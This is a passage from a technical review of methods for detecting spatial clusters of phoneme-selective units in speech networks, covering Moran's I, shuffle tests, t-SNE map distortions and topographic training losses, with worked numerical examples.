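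For example, a 4 by 4 grid might have eight units selective for /s/ (x = 1) and eight that are not (x = 0). The average is 0.5, so each unit differs from it by 0.5 and the denominator is 16 × 0.5² = 4. Counting only horizontal and vertical neighbours, the grid has 24 pairs. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so W is 48.

If the selective units fill the left half, 20 pairs match and the 4 pairs that cross the border between the halves don't. The top of the fraction is 2 × (20 − 4) × 0.25 = 8, so I = (16/48) × (8/4) = 0.67. On a checkerboard, none of the 24 pairs match, and I is −1.

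The value expected at random is −1/(N − 1), which is −1/15 here, rather than zero. For any selective unit, the other 15 positions hold seven selective units and eight unselective ones, so a neighbour is slightly more likely to differ than to match.

The result also depends on which units count as neighbours. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024), a study of a text model with a trained layout, included units that touch only at a corner. The table shows how including them affects the result for four arrangements of the small grid.

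| Arrangement | I, shared edges only | I, edges and corners |
|---|---|---|
| Left half selective | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Two opposite quarters selective | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Checkerboard | −1 | −0.14 |
| Even gradient (columns of 3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Moran's I cannot distinguish one solid patch from an even gradient, because both get the same score. It also doesn't reliably distinguish one patch from two, because its value depends on the length of the borders between selective and unselective units. On a 28 by 28 grid, the size that Rathi and colleagues used, a selective left half scores 0.96 and two diagonally opposite selective quarters score 0.93, if only units that share an edge count as neighbors. Borders lower the score less on a larger grid, so researchers shouldn't compare values from layers of different sizes.

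The example uses 0 and 1 for simplicity, but a real analysis should use each unit's full selectivity value, such as d′. Rathi and colleagues warn that setting weak values to zero before calculating Moran's I inflates it by creating patches of identical zeros.

Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, calculated Moran's I for each layer of audio networks and averaged the scores across layers. They mapped preferences for sound frequency, for speech over other sounds and for music over other sounds, but not for phonemes. An average across layers can hide strong clustering in a single layer, so a phoneme study should report each layer's score separately.

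### Island Moran's I

A map can score high on Moran's I even if few of its units have a reliable preference, because weak values can also vary smoothly. Rathi and colleagues found an example in Topoformer-BERT, another text model whose units have a spatial layout. Its map of preferences for verbs or nouns had a Moran's I of 0.66, but only about 11% of its units showed a significant preference.

They therefore also calculated island Moran's I. An "island" is a contiguous patch of units with significant selectivity. The method calculates Moran's I within each island and averages the results over all islands, regardless of size. Topoformer-BERT scored −0.51. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who used the method for responses to human voices, required at least eight points per island on their map of the brain.

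Island Moran's I measures whether selectivity varies smoothly within a patch and does not test whether the patch exists. Suppose the eight selective units in the left half of the small grid have selectivity values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the top row to the bottom, with both units in each row equal. If units that share an edge count as neighbors and the mean is taken over the patch alone, the score is 0.6. Reordering the rows to 3, 1, 4, 2 lowers the score to −0.2, although the patch's shape and values are the same. If all eight units are equally selective, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

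Very small islands distort the average score. An island of two units with different values always scores −1, because one unit is above their mean and the other is equally far below it. Such islands may have contributed to Topoformer-BERT's negative score. The average also ignores island size, so if one island of 300 units scores 0.8 and ten tiny islands each score −0.2, the average is −0.11. Researchers should therefore also report the number and sizes of the islands.

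### Distance on the layout and similarity of profiles

Moran's I covers one phoneme at a time. To include all phonemes at once, researchers can measure how far apart each pair of units is on the layout and how similar their selectivity profiles are, then correlate the two measures across pairs. If units with similar profiles are close together, the correlation is negative. Some studies replace distance with closeness, such as the 1/(1 + distance) used by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which reverses the sign.

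In a hypothetical row of four units, two respond only to stops and two respond only to fricatives. Units of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and units of different kinds have a similarity of 0. If units of the same kind are next to each other, the correlation between distance and similarity is −0.63. If the two kinds alternate, it is +0.32.

The order stop, fricative, fricative, stop also gives +0.32, despite the fricative patch in the middle, because the two stop units are similar but far apart. So a phoneme with several distant patches can weaken the correlation even if every patch is tight. Plotting average similarity at each distance is more informative than a single number. Researchers can also restrict the calculation to nearby pairs, as Rathi and colleagues did when they used this correlation to train their model. In a model trained this way, the correlation partly measures how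 well the model fits its training objective.

An ordinary significance test is unreliable because the pairs of units aren't independent. A 28 by 28 grid has 784 units but 306,936 pairs, and each unit appears in 783 of them. *Topoformer* (2025) instead compared its result with shuffled data. In brain scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation between responses at two points fell with the distance between them, and the size of this effect was outside the range found in the shuffled data.

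### The basic shuffle test

The same approach works for every score on a layout:

1. Calculate the score for the real map.
2. Keep the selectivity values but assign them to positions at random. When comparing whole profiles, move each profile as one piece.
3. Recalculate the score, and repeat this at least 1,000 times to obtain a null distribution.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled maps that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles). For a correlation with distance, count those that score at least as low.

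The grid is small enough to calculate the p-value exactly. Eight selective units can occupy 16 positions in 12,870 ways, and only four of these reach a Moran's I of 0.67, the ones that fill the left, right, top or bottom half. The exact p-value is therefore 4/12,870, or 0.0003. With 1,000 random shuffles, probably none would reach 0.67, and the formula would give 1/1,001, or about 0.001. More shuffles could give a smaller p-value even though the strength of the clustering would be the same.

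An effect size avoids that confusion. The shuffled maps average −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the real map is 0.73, or 3.8 standard deviations, above their average. The raw difference measures the strength of clustering better, because the standard deviation shrinks as the grid grows. On a 28 by 28 grid, the standard deviation is about 0.026, so a Moran's I of just 0.1 would be about four standard deviations above chance.

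Each shuffled map must also go through the same processing as the real one. Rathi and colleagues smoothed their model's responses to imitate brain scans, which raised Moran's I from 0.11 to 0.60 in a version trained without spatial pressure. A smoothed map must therefore be compared with maps whose positions were shuffled before smoothing.

A study that tests 40 phonemes should correct for having 40 chances to find a cluster. One way is to apply each shuffle to all 40 maps at once and keep the highest Moran's I. A phoneme then counts as clustered only if its score is higher than 95% of these maxima.

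The test assumes that, without clustering, any selectivity value could occur at any position. A computed layout breaks this assumption because the software has already put similar units together, so almost any such map will pass the test. Computed layouts therefore need a stricter null distribution.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Do profiles form separate groups? | Gap statistic or ePAIRS | More grouping than in artificial units with the same correlations between phonemes |
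| Do units selective for /s/ form one patch? | Moran's I, and the share of selective units in the largest patch | Both well above the shuffled maps |
| Do they form several patches? | Moran's I, and the number and sizes of patches | High Moran's I, and several patches larger than those in shuffled maps |
| Does selectivity vary smoothly inside a patch? | Island Moran's I | A clearly positive score in patches of reasonable size |
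| Do preferences change gradually across phonemes? | Distance–similarity correlation, and the differences between neighbours | Similarity falls with distance, and there are no sharp borders |

Counting patches requires a rule for where a patch ends. Rathi and colleagues started from the most selective unit and repeatedly added its most selective neighbour until no neighbour passed the significance threshold. They then looked for the next patch, and discarded patches with fewer than 10 units. A loose threshold can create a large patch even if the selective units are placed at random. On a large grid, once about 59% of the units pass, most of them join into one patch through shared edges. If units that touch only at corners also count as neighbours, about 41% is enough.

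Differences between neighbouring units distinguish a gradient from patches with sharp borders, whereas Moran's I did not distinguish them on the small grid. In the gradient, all 12 horizontal pairs differ by one step. When only the left half is selective, the four pairs at the border differ by the full amount and the other eight don't differ.

A single patch of units may also produce a high Moran's I for several phonemes. If one patch responds to all voiced stops, it will appear in the maps for /b/, /d/ and /g/, and the same units will account for all three high scores. Comparing the maps, or the units' whole response profiles, shows whether each phoneme has its own patch or the units group by phonetic feature.

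## Do units form phoneme groups in networks trained without a layout?

When software arranges the units of an ordinary speech recogniser on a flat map according to their responses, clear phoneme regions appear. The software computes this layout, so the regions show that some units have similar selectivity profiles, not that those units are near each other in the network. The software also affects how large a region looks and whether a phoneme has one region or several.

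### A map of an acoustic model's units

In 2016, Sim mapped the hidden units of the seven-layer acoustic model on which he also tested pruning. The network had learned from the Aurora 4 speech recordings to assign each frame to one of 2,031 sound classes that depend on the neighbouring phonemes. The recogniser that used it got 12.5% of words wrong. Building the map took four steps:

1. List each unit's shares of activity for the 40 labels.
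2. Place all the units on a plane with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which puts units with similar lists of numbers near each other.
3. Draw lines between neighbouring dots so that they form a mesh of triangles.
4. Divide the mesh into one region per label.

On the finished map, silence was at the top left, /v/ at the top, /p/ at the top right and the vowel of "day" at the bottom left. The vowels of "bed" and "my" had adjacent regions. The most selective units were mostly near the edge of the map and the least selective ones in the middle.

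Sim then coloured the map by the units' responses to single frames. For a frame of silence, the active units were mostly in the silence region. As a recording went from silence to /aa/, the activity moved from the top left to the bottom right. This would be a modest independent check if he took the frames from recordings not used to build the map, but he doesn't say whether he did.

All seven layers share one map, so two neighbouring dots can represent a unit in the first layer and a unit in the seventh. The lines between dots aren't connections in the network, and they can join units in the same layer or units several layers apart.

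### How each phoneme gets a single region

The last step guarantees that every phoneme has exactly one connected region. According to Fábry, who rebuilt the method, the software starts each phoneme's region from a seed, the unit with the highest share for that phoneme when averaged with its neighbours on the mesh. The region grows by adding adjoining units where the phoneme ranks first, then those where it ranks first or second, and so on until every unit belongs to a region.

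A row of five units and two phonemes shows what can go wrong.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for /s/ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Share for /b/ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Region | /s/ | /s/ | /b/ | /b/ | /b/ |

The seeds are unit 1 for /s/ and unit 4 for /b/. Unit 5 prefers /s/, but the /b/ units separate it from the /s/ region. The second round adds it to the /b/ region because /b/ is its second preference. The map then shows a single region for each phoneme, although the units that prefer /s/ are in two separate places.

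Fábry found a case of this in the third layer of one network, where the units most active during silence formed two areas, at the top and bottom of the map. The silence region covered only the top area, because the seed was there and the regions of other phonemes lay between the two.

The sizes of the regions change just as easily. In that layer of 2,048 units, /t/, /s/ and silence together took about 60% of the units, while the regions for 17 phonemes contained only their seed. After Fábry adjusted for how often each phoneme occurred, the region for /t/ shrank from 461 units to 24 and the one for /f/ grew from 1 to 182. The region for /d/ grew from 3 units to 188, but the one for /b/ grew only from 1 to 8. According to Fábry, this is because the /d/ region was the first to reach units that preferred /b/.

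Sim suggested that phonemes with larger regions are harder to classify and therefore need more units. This is doubtful, because the region for /t/ lost 95% of its units while the network stayed the same.

### How t-SNE changes distances and gaps

t-SNE doesn't try to reproduce the distances between profiles. It first converts them into similarities:

p(j|i) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between the profiles of units i and j. The software sets the bandwidth σᵢ separately for each unit so that every unit has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. On the map, the similarity of two dots is proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance between them. The software averages p(j|i) and p(i|j), then moves the dots until the similarities on the map match those between the profiles as closely as possible.

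Similarity falls more slowly with distance on the map than it does between profiles, so the map widens gaps. Suppose a unit has one neighbour whose profile is 1 bandwidth away and another whose profile is 3 bandwidths away. Their similarities to the unit are 0.61 and 0.011, a ratio of about 55. If the first neighbour is at distance 1 on the map, the second has to be at 10.4, rather than 3, to give the same ratio.

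Long distances, by contrast, mean very little. A unit 5 bandwidths away has a similarity of about 0.000004, and one 10 bandwidths away has a similarity even closer to zero. This difference is too small to have much effect on which unit t-SNE places farther away. Silence and /aa/ may therefore be at opposite corners of the map even if other phonemes differ more from silence than /aa/ does.

Density is unreliable too. If the distances within a group were ten times as large, the bandwidths would also be about ten times as large, and the similarities would stay the same. A group of nearly identical units can therefore look as tight as a group of loosely similar ones.

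In 2022, Krug and colleagues found that empty space could make a map of a network misleading. The network classified handwritten digits, and their software coloured the space between dots by blending the colours of the nearest ones, with red for high activity. On the t-SNE map for the digit 0, empty space surrounded the most active units, so red spread into it. This made it look as if most units were highly active, even though they weren't.

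A line of ten units, with only the middle two active, shows the size of this effect. If the units are evenly spaced, 22% of the line is coloured as at least half active, close to the 20% of units that are active. But if the line is 100 pixels long, with the active units at 45 and 55 and the nearest inactive ones at 10 and 90, the coloured share rises to 45%.

The result also depends on the starting positions, which are usually random, and changing a few units can rearrange the whole map. Positions on separately computed maps aren't comparable, so Fábry placed all the networks being compared on one map.

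The scale of the responses can also shape the map. One of Fábry's networks used recurrent units with negative as well as positive responses, which Fábry had to rescale to lie between 0 and 1. On the map, its units formed a small arc far from those of the other networks. Suppose a unit responds with 0.2 to /s/ and 0 to two other phonemes, so that /s/ accounts for all of its activity. Rescaling the range from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 changes these responses to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the share for /s/ drops to 37.5%. This makes all the units look unselective and therefore alike. Fábry blamed the rescaling for the arc and drew no conclusions about how that network's units were organised.

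### Topographic activation maps

Krug and colleagues looked for a layout without misleading gaps. They called the results topographic activation maps, after the maps of brain activity neuroscientists make from electrodes on the scalp. For each group of inputs, such as all images of a 0, they subtracted each unit's overall average response from its average response to that group, as in the activation profiles for speech.

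They compared 11 ways of placing the units. Six were basic methods:

| Method | How it places the units |
|---|---|
| Self-organising map | Trains a grid of model profiles and gives each unit the position of the most similar one |
| Co-activation graph | Links the 7.5% most similar pairs of units and draws linked units together |
| Principal component analysis | Uses the two directions in which the profiles vary most |
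| t-SNE | Keeps units with similar profiles close together |
| UMAP | Also keeps similar units together, with a different similarity formula |
| Particle swarm | Starts from random positions, pulls similar units together and spreads all units out |

The other five methods started from one of the first five layouts and then applied only a spreading force, which depends on the distance D between two dots and ignores their responses:

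force = 1.5 / (D + 1)³ − 15·e^(−D/2)

With these constants, the force between two dots is negative up to a distance of about 24, which pushes them apart, and positive beyond it, which pulls them together very weakly. This produces a round map of evenly spaced dots.

Even spacing corrects enlarged regions, but it also closes real gaps. If a layer contains two separate groups of profiles, t-SNE may exaggerate the space between them, while the spreading force removes it. Two separate groups could therefore look much like a continuous gradation on the final map, so tests for separate groups should use the original profiles.

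The methods also produced different numbers of regions. The self-organising map spread sets of units that were active together across several regions, because it allows distant grid positions to have similar profiles. A phoneme with two patches on such a map may have only one on another map of the same units.

### What the quality scores measure

To score a map, Krug and colleagues blurred its image by ten different amounts and measured how much the colours changed. A map whose neighbouring units have similar values changes little. They also measured the change after shrinking the image and enlarging it again. For two further scores, they counted the connected red and blue patches and measured their average size, treating a few large patches as good. A blank map would get a perfect blur score, and the team noted that a map with a single large patch is uninformative.

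The baseline layout used random unit positions and only the spreading force. Every layout was computed 100 times. UMAP followed by spreading had the best patch scores for a simple network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and the best scores on every measure for a small convolutional network. In the simple network, the particle swarm scored about as badly as the baseline.

A layout method that positions units by their responses should beat a baseline that ignores those responses, whatever the network has learned. The comparison therefore tests the layout software rather than the network, and a high score shows only that the software placed similar units together.

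Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the scores more closely and found that the blur and resizing scores matched the visual impression poorly. A new score, size-weighted convexity, multiplies each patch's share of the map by a measure of how compact its outline is:

score = (patch area / map area) × (length of the tightest outline without dents / length of the actual outline)

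A patch that covers 30% of the map and has an outline of 120 pixels, which would be 90 pixels without the dents, scores 0.3 × 90/120 = 0.225. The software averages the scores of the red patches and the blue patches separately, then averages the two results.

This score is a poor measure of phoneme selectivity because it increases with patch size. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 units in a layer respond only to /p/ and form a perfectly compact patch. The patch covers about 1% of an evenly spaced map and scores about 0.01. A large patch of units with a slight preference for all consonants would score far higher.

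Krug concluded that a map's visual quality doesn't imply that it represents useful information, and two results support this. The convolutional network produced a grid of responses for each filter, and Krug had to reduce each grid to one value to colour the map. When Krug used the maximum, most of the map turned red, and even the baseline that ignored the responses often scored highly. In another comparison, the highest scores came from images in which the digits' positions varied and the software had not aligned them, although averaging such images blurs the profiles.

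These layout tests all used image classifiers, so they don't show which method would work best for phonemes. They also involved only ten groups, and with 40 phonemes a flat map has to leave out more of the differences between units.

### Why the regions are not evidence of location

A layout made from phoneme responses puts units with similar responses together by construction. Sorting 16 randomly placed units into the even gradient of the earlier 4 by 4 example raises Moran's I from an average of −0.07 to 0.67 without changing the network or its responses.

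Phoneme regions don't show that training produced the units' preferences. A unit with random weights can also prefer /s/ to vowels, so an untrained network would probably have an /s/ region too, but Sim and Fábry mapped only trained networks.

To judge whether regions on a computed layout are more pronounced than expected, researchers must repeat the whole procedure on comparison data, not just shuffle the positions on the finished layout. They could generate artificial units with the same correlations between phonemes as the real ones, compute a new layout for them, and score it in the same way. If the real layout scores higher than the artificial ones, this shows only that the units' profiles are unusually grouped, not that the units have a location in the network.

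### What researchers can still learn from such maps

The number of units that prefer each phoneme is useful, and researchers can find it without a map. They can average each unit's responses to each phoneme, then count the units whose average is highest for /s/, for example. This avoids the distortions of t-SNE and the competition between growing regions.

In networks with sigmoid units, such as Sim's, even this count is partly arbitrary. If z is a unit's total input, σ the sigmoid function and a the outgoing weight, then

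a·σ(z) = a − a·σ(−z)

If we reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and add each original outgoing weight to the bias of the unit that receives it, the network's output doesn't change. But a unit that responded with 1 to /s/ and 0 to everything else now responds with 0 to /s/ and 1 to everything else. With 40 labels, its normalised entropy rises from 0 to 0.99. The unit therefore moves from the /s/ region to the middle of the map, among the unselective units, even though its role in the network is the same.

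A common map can also show differences between layers. On Sim's map, the first layer's units were spread fairly evenly apart from a few empty areas, while many of the third layer's units were in the /th/ region. Although t-SNE distorts density, it treats units from both layers alike, so researchers can compare the percentage of each layer's units in that region. Separate maps for each layer don't allow this, and Krug warns that they are hard to compare fairly because both the maps and their scores depend on the number of active units and the size of their responses.

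A more demanding test is whether a layout predicts responses that weren't used to make it. Researchers could compute the layout from half of the speakers, then predict each unit's response to /s/ in the other half from the average response of its five nearest neighbours in the layout. If these predictions are much more accurate than predictions from five random units, neighbouring units have similar preferences that carry over to new speakers.

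The number of recordings limits this test for rare phonemes. Krug calculated activation profiles for a phoneme recogniser from random subsets of TIMIT, which has 23,556 examples of /s/ but only 99 of syllabic /ng/. For a given number of examples, the profiles of rare and common phonemes were about equally accurate. Splitting the speakers in half would leave about 50 examples of syllabic /ng/ in each half, so a prediction might fail because the profile is noisy rather than because the preference is unstable.

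Leaving out a phoneme would be a stronger test than leaving out speakers. If researchers compute the layout without /b/ and the units that respond to /b/ still form a patch, the units' preferences for other phonemes must predict their preference for /b/. The patch would probably disappear if researchers left out all the voiced stops, because units that respond to /b/ often respond to /d/ and /g/ too. Comparing the two results would show how much of the grouping comes from phonetic features.

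Krug and colleagues came close to this kind of test with images. They saved a digit classifier after each of 1,875 training steps, computed a layout from the final version, and used it to display all the earlier ones. The first shapes appeared after about 20 steps, and little changed after about 500. The layout didn't use responses from step 20, so it didn't guarantee those early shapes. They suggest that some units with similar final preferences already responded alike early in training.

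When the team mapped an image network's responses to faces from seven racial categories, they also made seven control maps from random sets of faces. The category maps were clearly easier to tell apart than the random ones. A speech study could use the same control by comparing its 40 phoneme maps with maps made from 40 random sets of frames.

Some questions about shared units can be answered without a layout. Lin and colleagues described each phoneme by a list of the units associated with it in MelHuBERT. When they arranged the phonemes, not the units, on a plane, phonemes with similar lists were close together. The lists could also show how many units two phonemes share. Suppose 100 of a layer's 3,072 units are associated with /b/, 120 with /d/, and 80 with both. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about four units.

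### Grouping by connection weights

The maps by Sim, Fábry and Krug and colleagues position units by their responses, so they do not show whether phoneme-responsive units also form groups in the network's connections. The connections are part of the network, while the positions on a map are computed from the responses. Finding phoneme groups in the connections would not be circular if researchers defined the groups without using the connection weights.

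Sim linked his map to the weights. He argued that engineers can replace a layer's weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which stores nearly the same weights in far fewer numbers, because hidden units have correlated responses. But low rank doesn't imply groups. Suppose 360 units each have two incoming weights, and the pairs, drawn as arrows of equal length, point in 360 evenly spaced directions. The matrix has a rank of only 2, but the units are spread evenly around a circle and form no groups.

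A direct test would start by assigning the units in two successive layers to groups according to the phonemes they prefer. It would then check whether strong connections mostly run between units of the same group:

Q = Σ [ w(g)/m − out(g)·in(g)/m² ]

The sum runs over the groups. Here w(g) is the total strength of connections from group g in the first layer to group g in the second, out(g) is the total for all connections leaving group g in the first layer, in(g) is the total for all connections arriving at group g in the second, and m is the total for all connections. Q is 0 if connection strength is unrelated to the groups.

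Suppose the total strength is 10, and the units form two groups, one that prefers fricatives and one that prefers stops. Each group sends 4 to units with the same preference in the next layer and 1 to units with the other preference. Each group then contributes 4/10 − (5 × 5)/100 = 0.15, so Q is 0.30. If each group sent 2.5 to each group in the next layer, Q would be 0. Researchers could shuffle the phoneme preferences among the units of each layer to see how large Q gets by chance.

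Connection strength should account for how much the sending unit's response varies, for example by multiplying the weight by the response's standard deviation. Otherwise, rescaling a ReLU unit would change Q without changing what the network does. Positive and negative weights also need separate totals, because a strong negative connection from a fricative unit to a stop unit may help the network tell the two classes apart.

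Even a high Q would need careful interpretation, because some agreement between units' preferences and their connections is unavoidable. A second-layer unit, for example, may prefer fricatives because it has strong positive connections from fricative units. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same design would show how much training adds to the grouping. Researchers could also group first-layer units by their outgoing weights alone and check whether units in the same group prefer the same phonemes. In a feedforward network, these weights have no effect on the units' own responses.

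## Do phoneme groups form when a network is trained to place similar units together?

Phoneme groups form on a grid of units when the training loss assigns each phoneme a place there. There is much less evidence that they form when the loss only makes neighbouring units similar. When Krug and Stober tried such a loss in a speech recogniser in 2019, the responses to a phoneme stayed spread over many parts of the grid. Newer audio models with a similar loss form regions that respond more strongly to speech or voices than to other sounds, but their developers mapped these broad categories, not phonemes. In all of these networks, each unit's position is fixed before training starts, so it can influence what the unit learns.

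### Giving each phoneme a place on the grid

Tan, Sim and Gales (2015), in *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, introduced a method now called stimulated training, which constrains an acoustic model's training so that different regions of each hidden layer become active for different phonemes. Regions of activity became visible on the grid, and the network classified speech as well as before.

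In *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, Wu, Karanasou and colleagues (2016) applied the method to larger tasks. Their acoustic model had five hidden layers, each with 1,024 sigmoid units arranged in a 32 by 32 grid. To choose a position for each phoneme, they averaged its acoustic measurements over the training recordings and used t-SNE to place these averages on a plane, so phonemes that sound alike tended to get nearby positions.

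At each frame, the alignment gives the phoneme p that the speaker is producing. The target for unit i is

g(i) = exp(−d(i, p)² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−d(j, p)² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the unit and the phoneme's position, and σ sets the width of the region. The targets of a layer add up to 1. To compare them with the units' actual responses h, the software turns the responses into shares that also add up to 1:

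h̄(i) = h(i)·β(i) / Σⱼ h(j)·β(j)

Here β(i) is the square root of the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights, so a strong response counts for little if it barely affects the next layer. Training then minimises

recognition loss + η × Σᵢ g(i)·log [g(i) / h̄(i)]

with the second term averaged over frames and added up over layers. The constant η sets the strength of the pressure.

Suppose a row of three units has targets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 during /s/. The sum is 0.50 if the units' shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but only 0.04 if they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training therefore moves the response to /s/ towards the left end of the row.

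The regions in this experiment were very broad. Wu and colleagues scaled the phoneme positions to fit a square with sides of length 1 and set σ² to 0.1. If the unit positions use the same scale, a target falls to half its peak at a distance of 0.37, and a circle of that radius covers 44% of the grid. The targets for about 40 phonemes therefore overlap heavily, and a unit close to the position of /s/ also has a high target for /sh/ and many other phonemes.

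The researchers plotted the first hidden layer's responses to one frame of "ay", the vowel in "my". The ordinary network showed no pattern, but in the stimulated network the units near the position of "ay" responded most strongly. This confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show how phoneme-responsive units are naturally arranged, because the loss specified the arrangement. Nor does any grouping of similar phonemes, such as the fricatives, because t-SNE had already placed similar sounds near each other.

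A designer could use the same method to impose quite different regions. In *Improving interpretability and regularization in deep learning*, Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018) described a general version in which the labels determine whether the regions represent phonemes, types of noise or differences between speakers.

### Does the network use the imposed regions?

Tan and colleagues tested this by suppressing the activity in one region at a time. Accuracy fell more for the region's own phoneme than for the others, which shows that the later layers rely on the region's responses. This larger drop is expected when training concentrates the response to a phoneme in one place. The work on MelHuBERT did not include this kind of phoneme-specific ablation.

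The regions also seem to help recognition. On a test set of U.S. broadcast news, Wu and colleagues' ordinary network got 12.7% of words wrong, while the stimulated network got 11.9% wrong with η set to 0.05. Stronger pressure helped less, with error rates of 12.1%, 12.5% and 12.6% as η rose to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The researchers had used this test set to choose the best η, which can exaggerate the benefit. On a second set, the error rate fell from 10.7% to 10.3%.

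The labels can also be letters. When the team gave positions to letters for telephone conversations in Javanese, the error rate fell from 60.5% to 60.0% at the best setting. The 2018 study reported gains on every task tested, including read newspaper text and telephone speech in eight languages. *Stimulated training for automatic speech recognition and keyword search* suggests that activating different regions for different sounds may help the network tell the sounds apart.

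Another possible explanation is regularisation. An extra term in the loss limits how closely a network can fit the quirks of its training recordings, which often improves accuracy on new ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could assign the phonemes to random positions on the grid. If errors fell by the same amount, placing similar phonemes next to each other would not matter. Researchers could also assign the regions to arbitrary groups of frames to test whether the regions need to correspond to phonemes at all.

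Wu and colleagues' experiment on adapting to new speakers gives better evidence that neighbouring units have related functions. A recogniser can adapt by multiplying each unit's response by a factor learned from the new speaker's recording. Because this network had 5,120 such factors and the average recording was only about 11 seconds long, the researchers added a penalty that made the adapted responses of neighbouring units similar. The table shows word error rates on the first test set.

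| Network | No adaptation | Separate factor for each unit | Factors with neighbour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Stimulated | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.4% |

The penalty eliminated the benefit of adapting in the ordinary network, where neighbours are arbitrary, but slightly increased it in the stimulated network. The second test set showed the same pattern, though the differences were only 0.1 to 0.2 points. This comparison does not depend on anyone judging a phoneme map by eye.

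Some networks called "stimulated" have no phoneme regions. *Improving CTC Using Stimulated Learning for Sequence Modeling*, by Heymann, Sim and Li, uses the term for a method in which a second network supplies extra training targets to teach a recogniser how its output labels depend on one another.

### Smoothness without phoneme labels

A loss can also make neighbours similar without any information about phonemes. One option in the 2018 framework penalises the squared difference between each unit's response and those of the units around it at every frame. If phoneme regions appeared under such a loss, the labels could not have determined where they were.

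Krug and Stober's experiment is the most direct test of this idea in a speech recogniser. They trained a convolutional network and arranged its filters on grids, 16 by 16 for layers with 256 filters and 64 by 32 for layers with 2,048. Their loss compared the filters' weights, not their responses. For each filter, it calculated the cosine similarity to the others in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and gave closer filters more influence:

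influence = (1 / distance) / sum of 1 / distance over the neighbourhood

The four filters that share an edge with the centre are at distance 1, and the four at the corners are at distance 1.41. Excluding the centre, each edge neighbour gets 14.6% of the influence and each corner neighbour gets 10.4%. The paper states that training minimised this similarity, which would make neighbours as different as possible. Since the aim was to place similar filters together, the researchers presumably maximised it or minimised its opposite.

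The researchers then mapped the second layer's responses to three example phonemes, using activation profiles averaged over time. The values did not change smoothly from one filter to the next on the grid. They averaged the values in 3 by 3 windows to get a smoother picture, but this makes neighbouring values more alike whether or not the filters respond similarly. The unsmoothed map is therefore the better evidence, and it suggests that the loss had a limited effect on phoneme responses.

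Krug and Stober next looked for the 3 by 3 region that responded most strongly to each phoneme. They computed the input that would most activate the filters in that region, first for each filter separately and then for all of them together. If the region specialised in the phoneme, this input should have resembled it, but they found no patterns typical of the phonemes. For the phoneme they write as /T/, many regions of the grid were strongly active, so the strongest one was probably only part of the network's response. They concluded that features were still spread over too many regions.

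That conclusion does not rule out clustering. A phoneme could have ten tight patches of filters with similar preferences and still have "too many regions" for this purpose. The researchers give no Moran's I or other clustering statistic, and they don't compare the maps with those of a network trained without the similarity loss. The maps therefore can't show whether, or how much, the loss increased the grouping of phoneme-responsive filters. Three phonemes in one layer are also a small sample.

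A local loss does little to gather all the filters for a phoneme in one place. Suppose 64 of the 256 filters on a 16 by 16 grid respond to /t/. The grid has 480 pairs of filters that share an edge, and the loss is lower when fewer of these pairs contain one filter that responds to /t/ and one that doesn't.

| Arrangement of the 64 filters | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|
| Random positions | About 181 |
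| Four separate 4 by 4 blocks | 64 |
| One 8 by 8 block | 32 |

Forming four blocks removes 117 mismatched pairs, and merging them into one removes only another 32. To merge, the blocks would also have to move past filters with other preferences, which could temporarily raise the loss. Training can therefore easily stop with several separate blocks. Krug and Stober suggested adding penalties that act across the whole grid and comparing the filters' activations instead of their weights.

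Filters with quite different weights can prefer the same phoneme, so a loss based on weights wouldn't necessarily pull them together. The units in Nagamine's network that responded to different versions of /t/ may be an example. If the grid has several /t/ regions, they might correspond to different versions of /t/. Mapping responses to /t/ after /s/ separately from responses to /t/ elsewhere would show whether they do.

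### How much smoothness can training produce?

Al-Tahan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the strength of the loss makes a large difference. Their models, called TopoAudio, learned to recognise 793 words, identify 432 speakers and classify background noise. As in the 2019 experiment, each unit is a convolutional filter and the loss acts on its weights. The software arranges the filters of a layer on a grid, blurs the grid by shrinking it to a third of its width and height and enlarging it again, and then compares each filter with its blurred version:

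loss = task loss − τ × average cosine similarity between original and blurred weights

Suppose three neighbouring filters have weights of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and blurring replaces each with their average, (0.67, 0.33). The cosine similarities between the original filters and their blurred versions are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, which average 0.75. If all three filters were the same, the average would be 1. The larger τ is, the more strongly training favours replacing the third filter with one like its neighbours.

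The team applied the loss to 16 layers and compared five versions of the network. "Smoothness" in the table is Moran's I, averaged over layers, for maps of sound frequency, fluctuation rate, and preferences for speech and music. The other columns show how accurately a simple classifier identified sounds from the network's final responses.

| τ | Smoothness | Spoken commands | Environmental sounds | Musical instruments |
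|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 | 86.68% | 81.69% | 98.29% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 86.88% | 81.46% | 98.50% |
| 25 | 0.22 | 87.89% | 80.62% | 98.39% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 87.57% | 80.84% | 98.36% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 86.85% | 80.32% | 98.72% |

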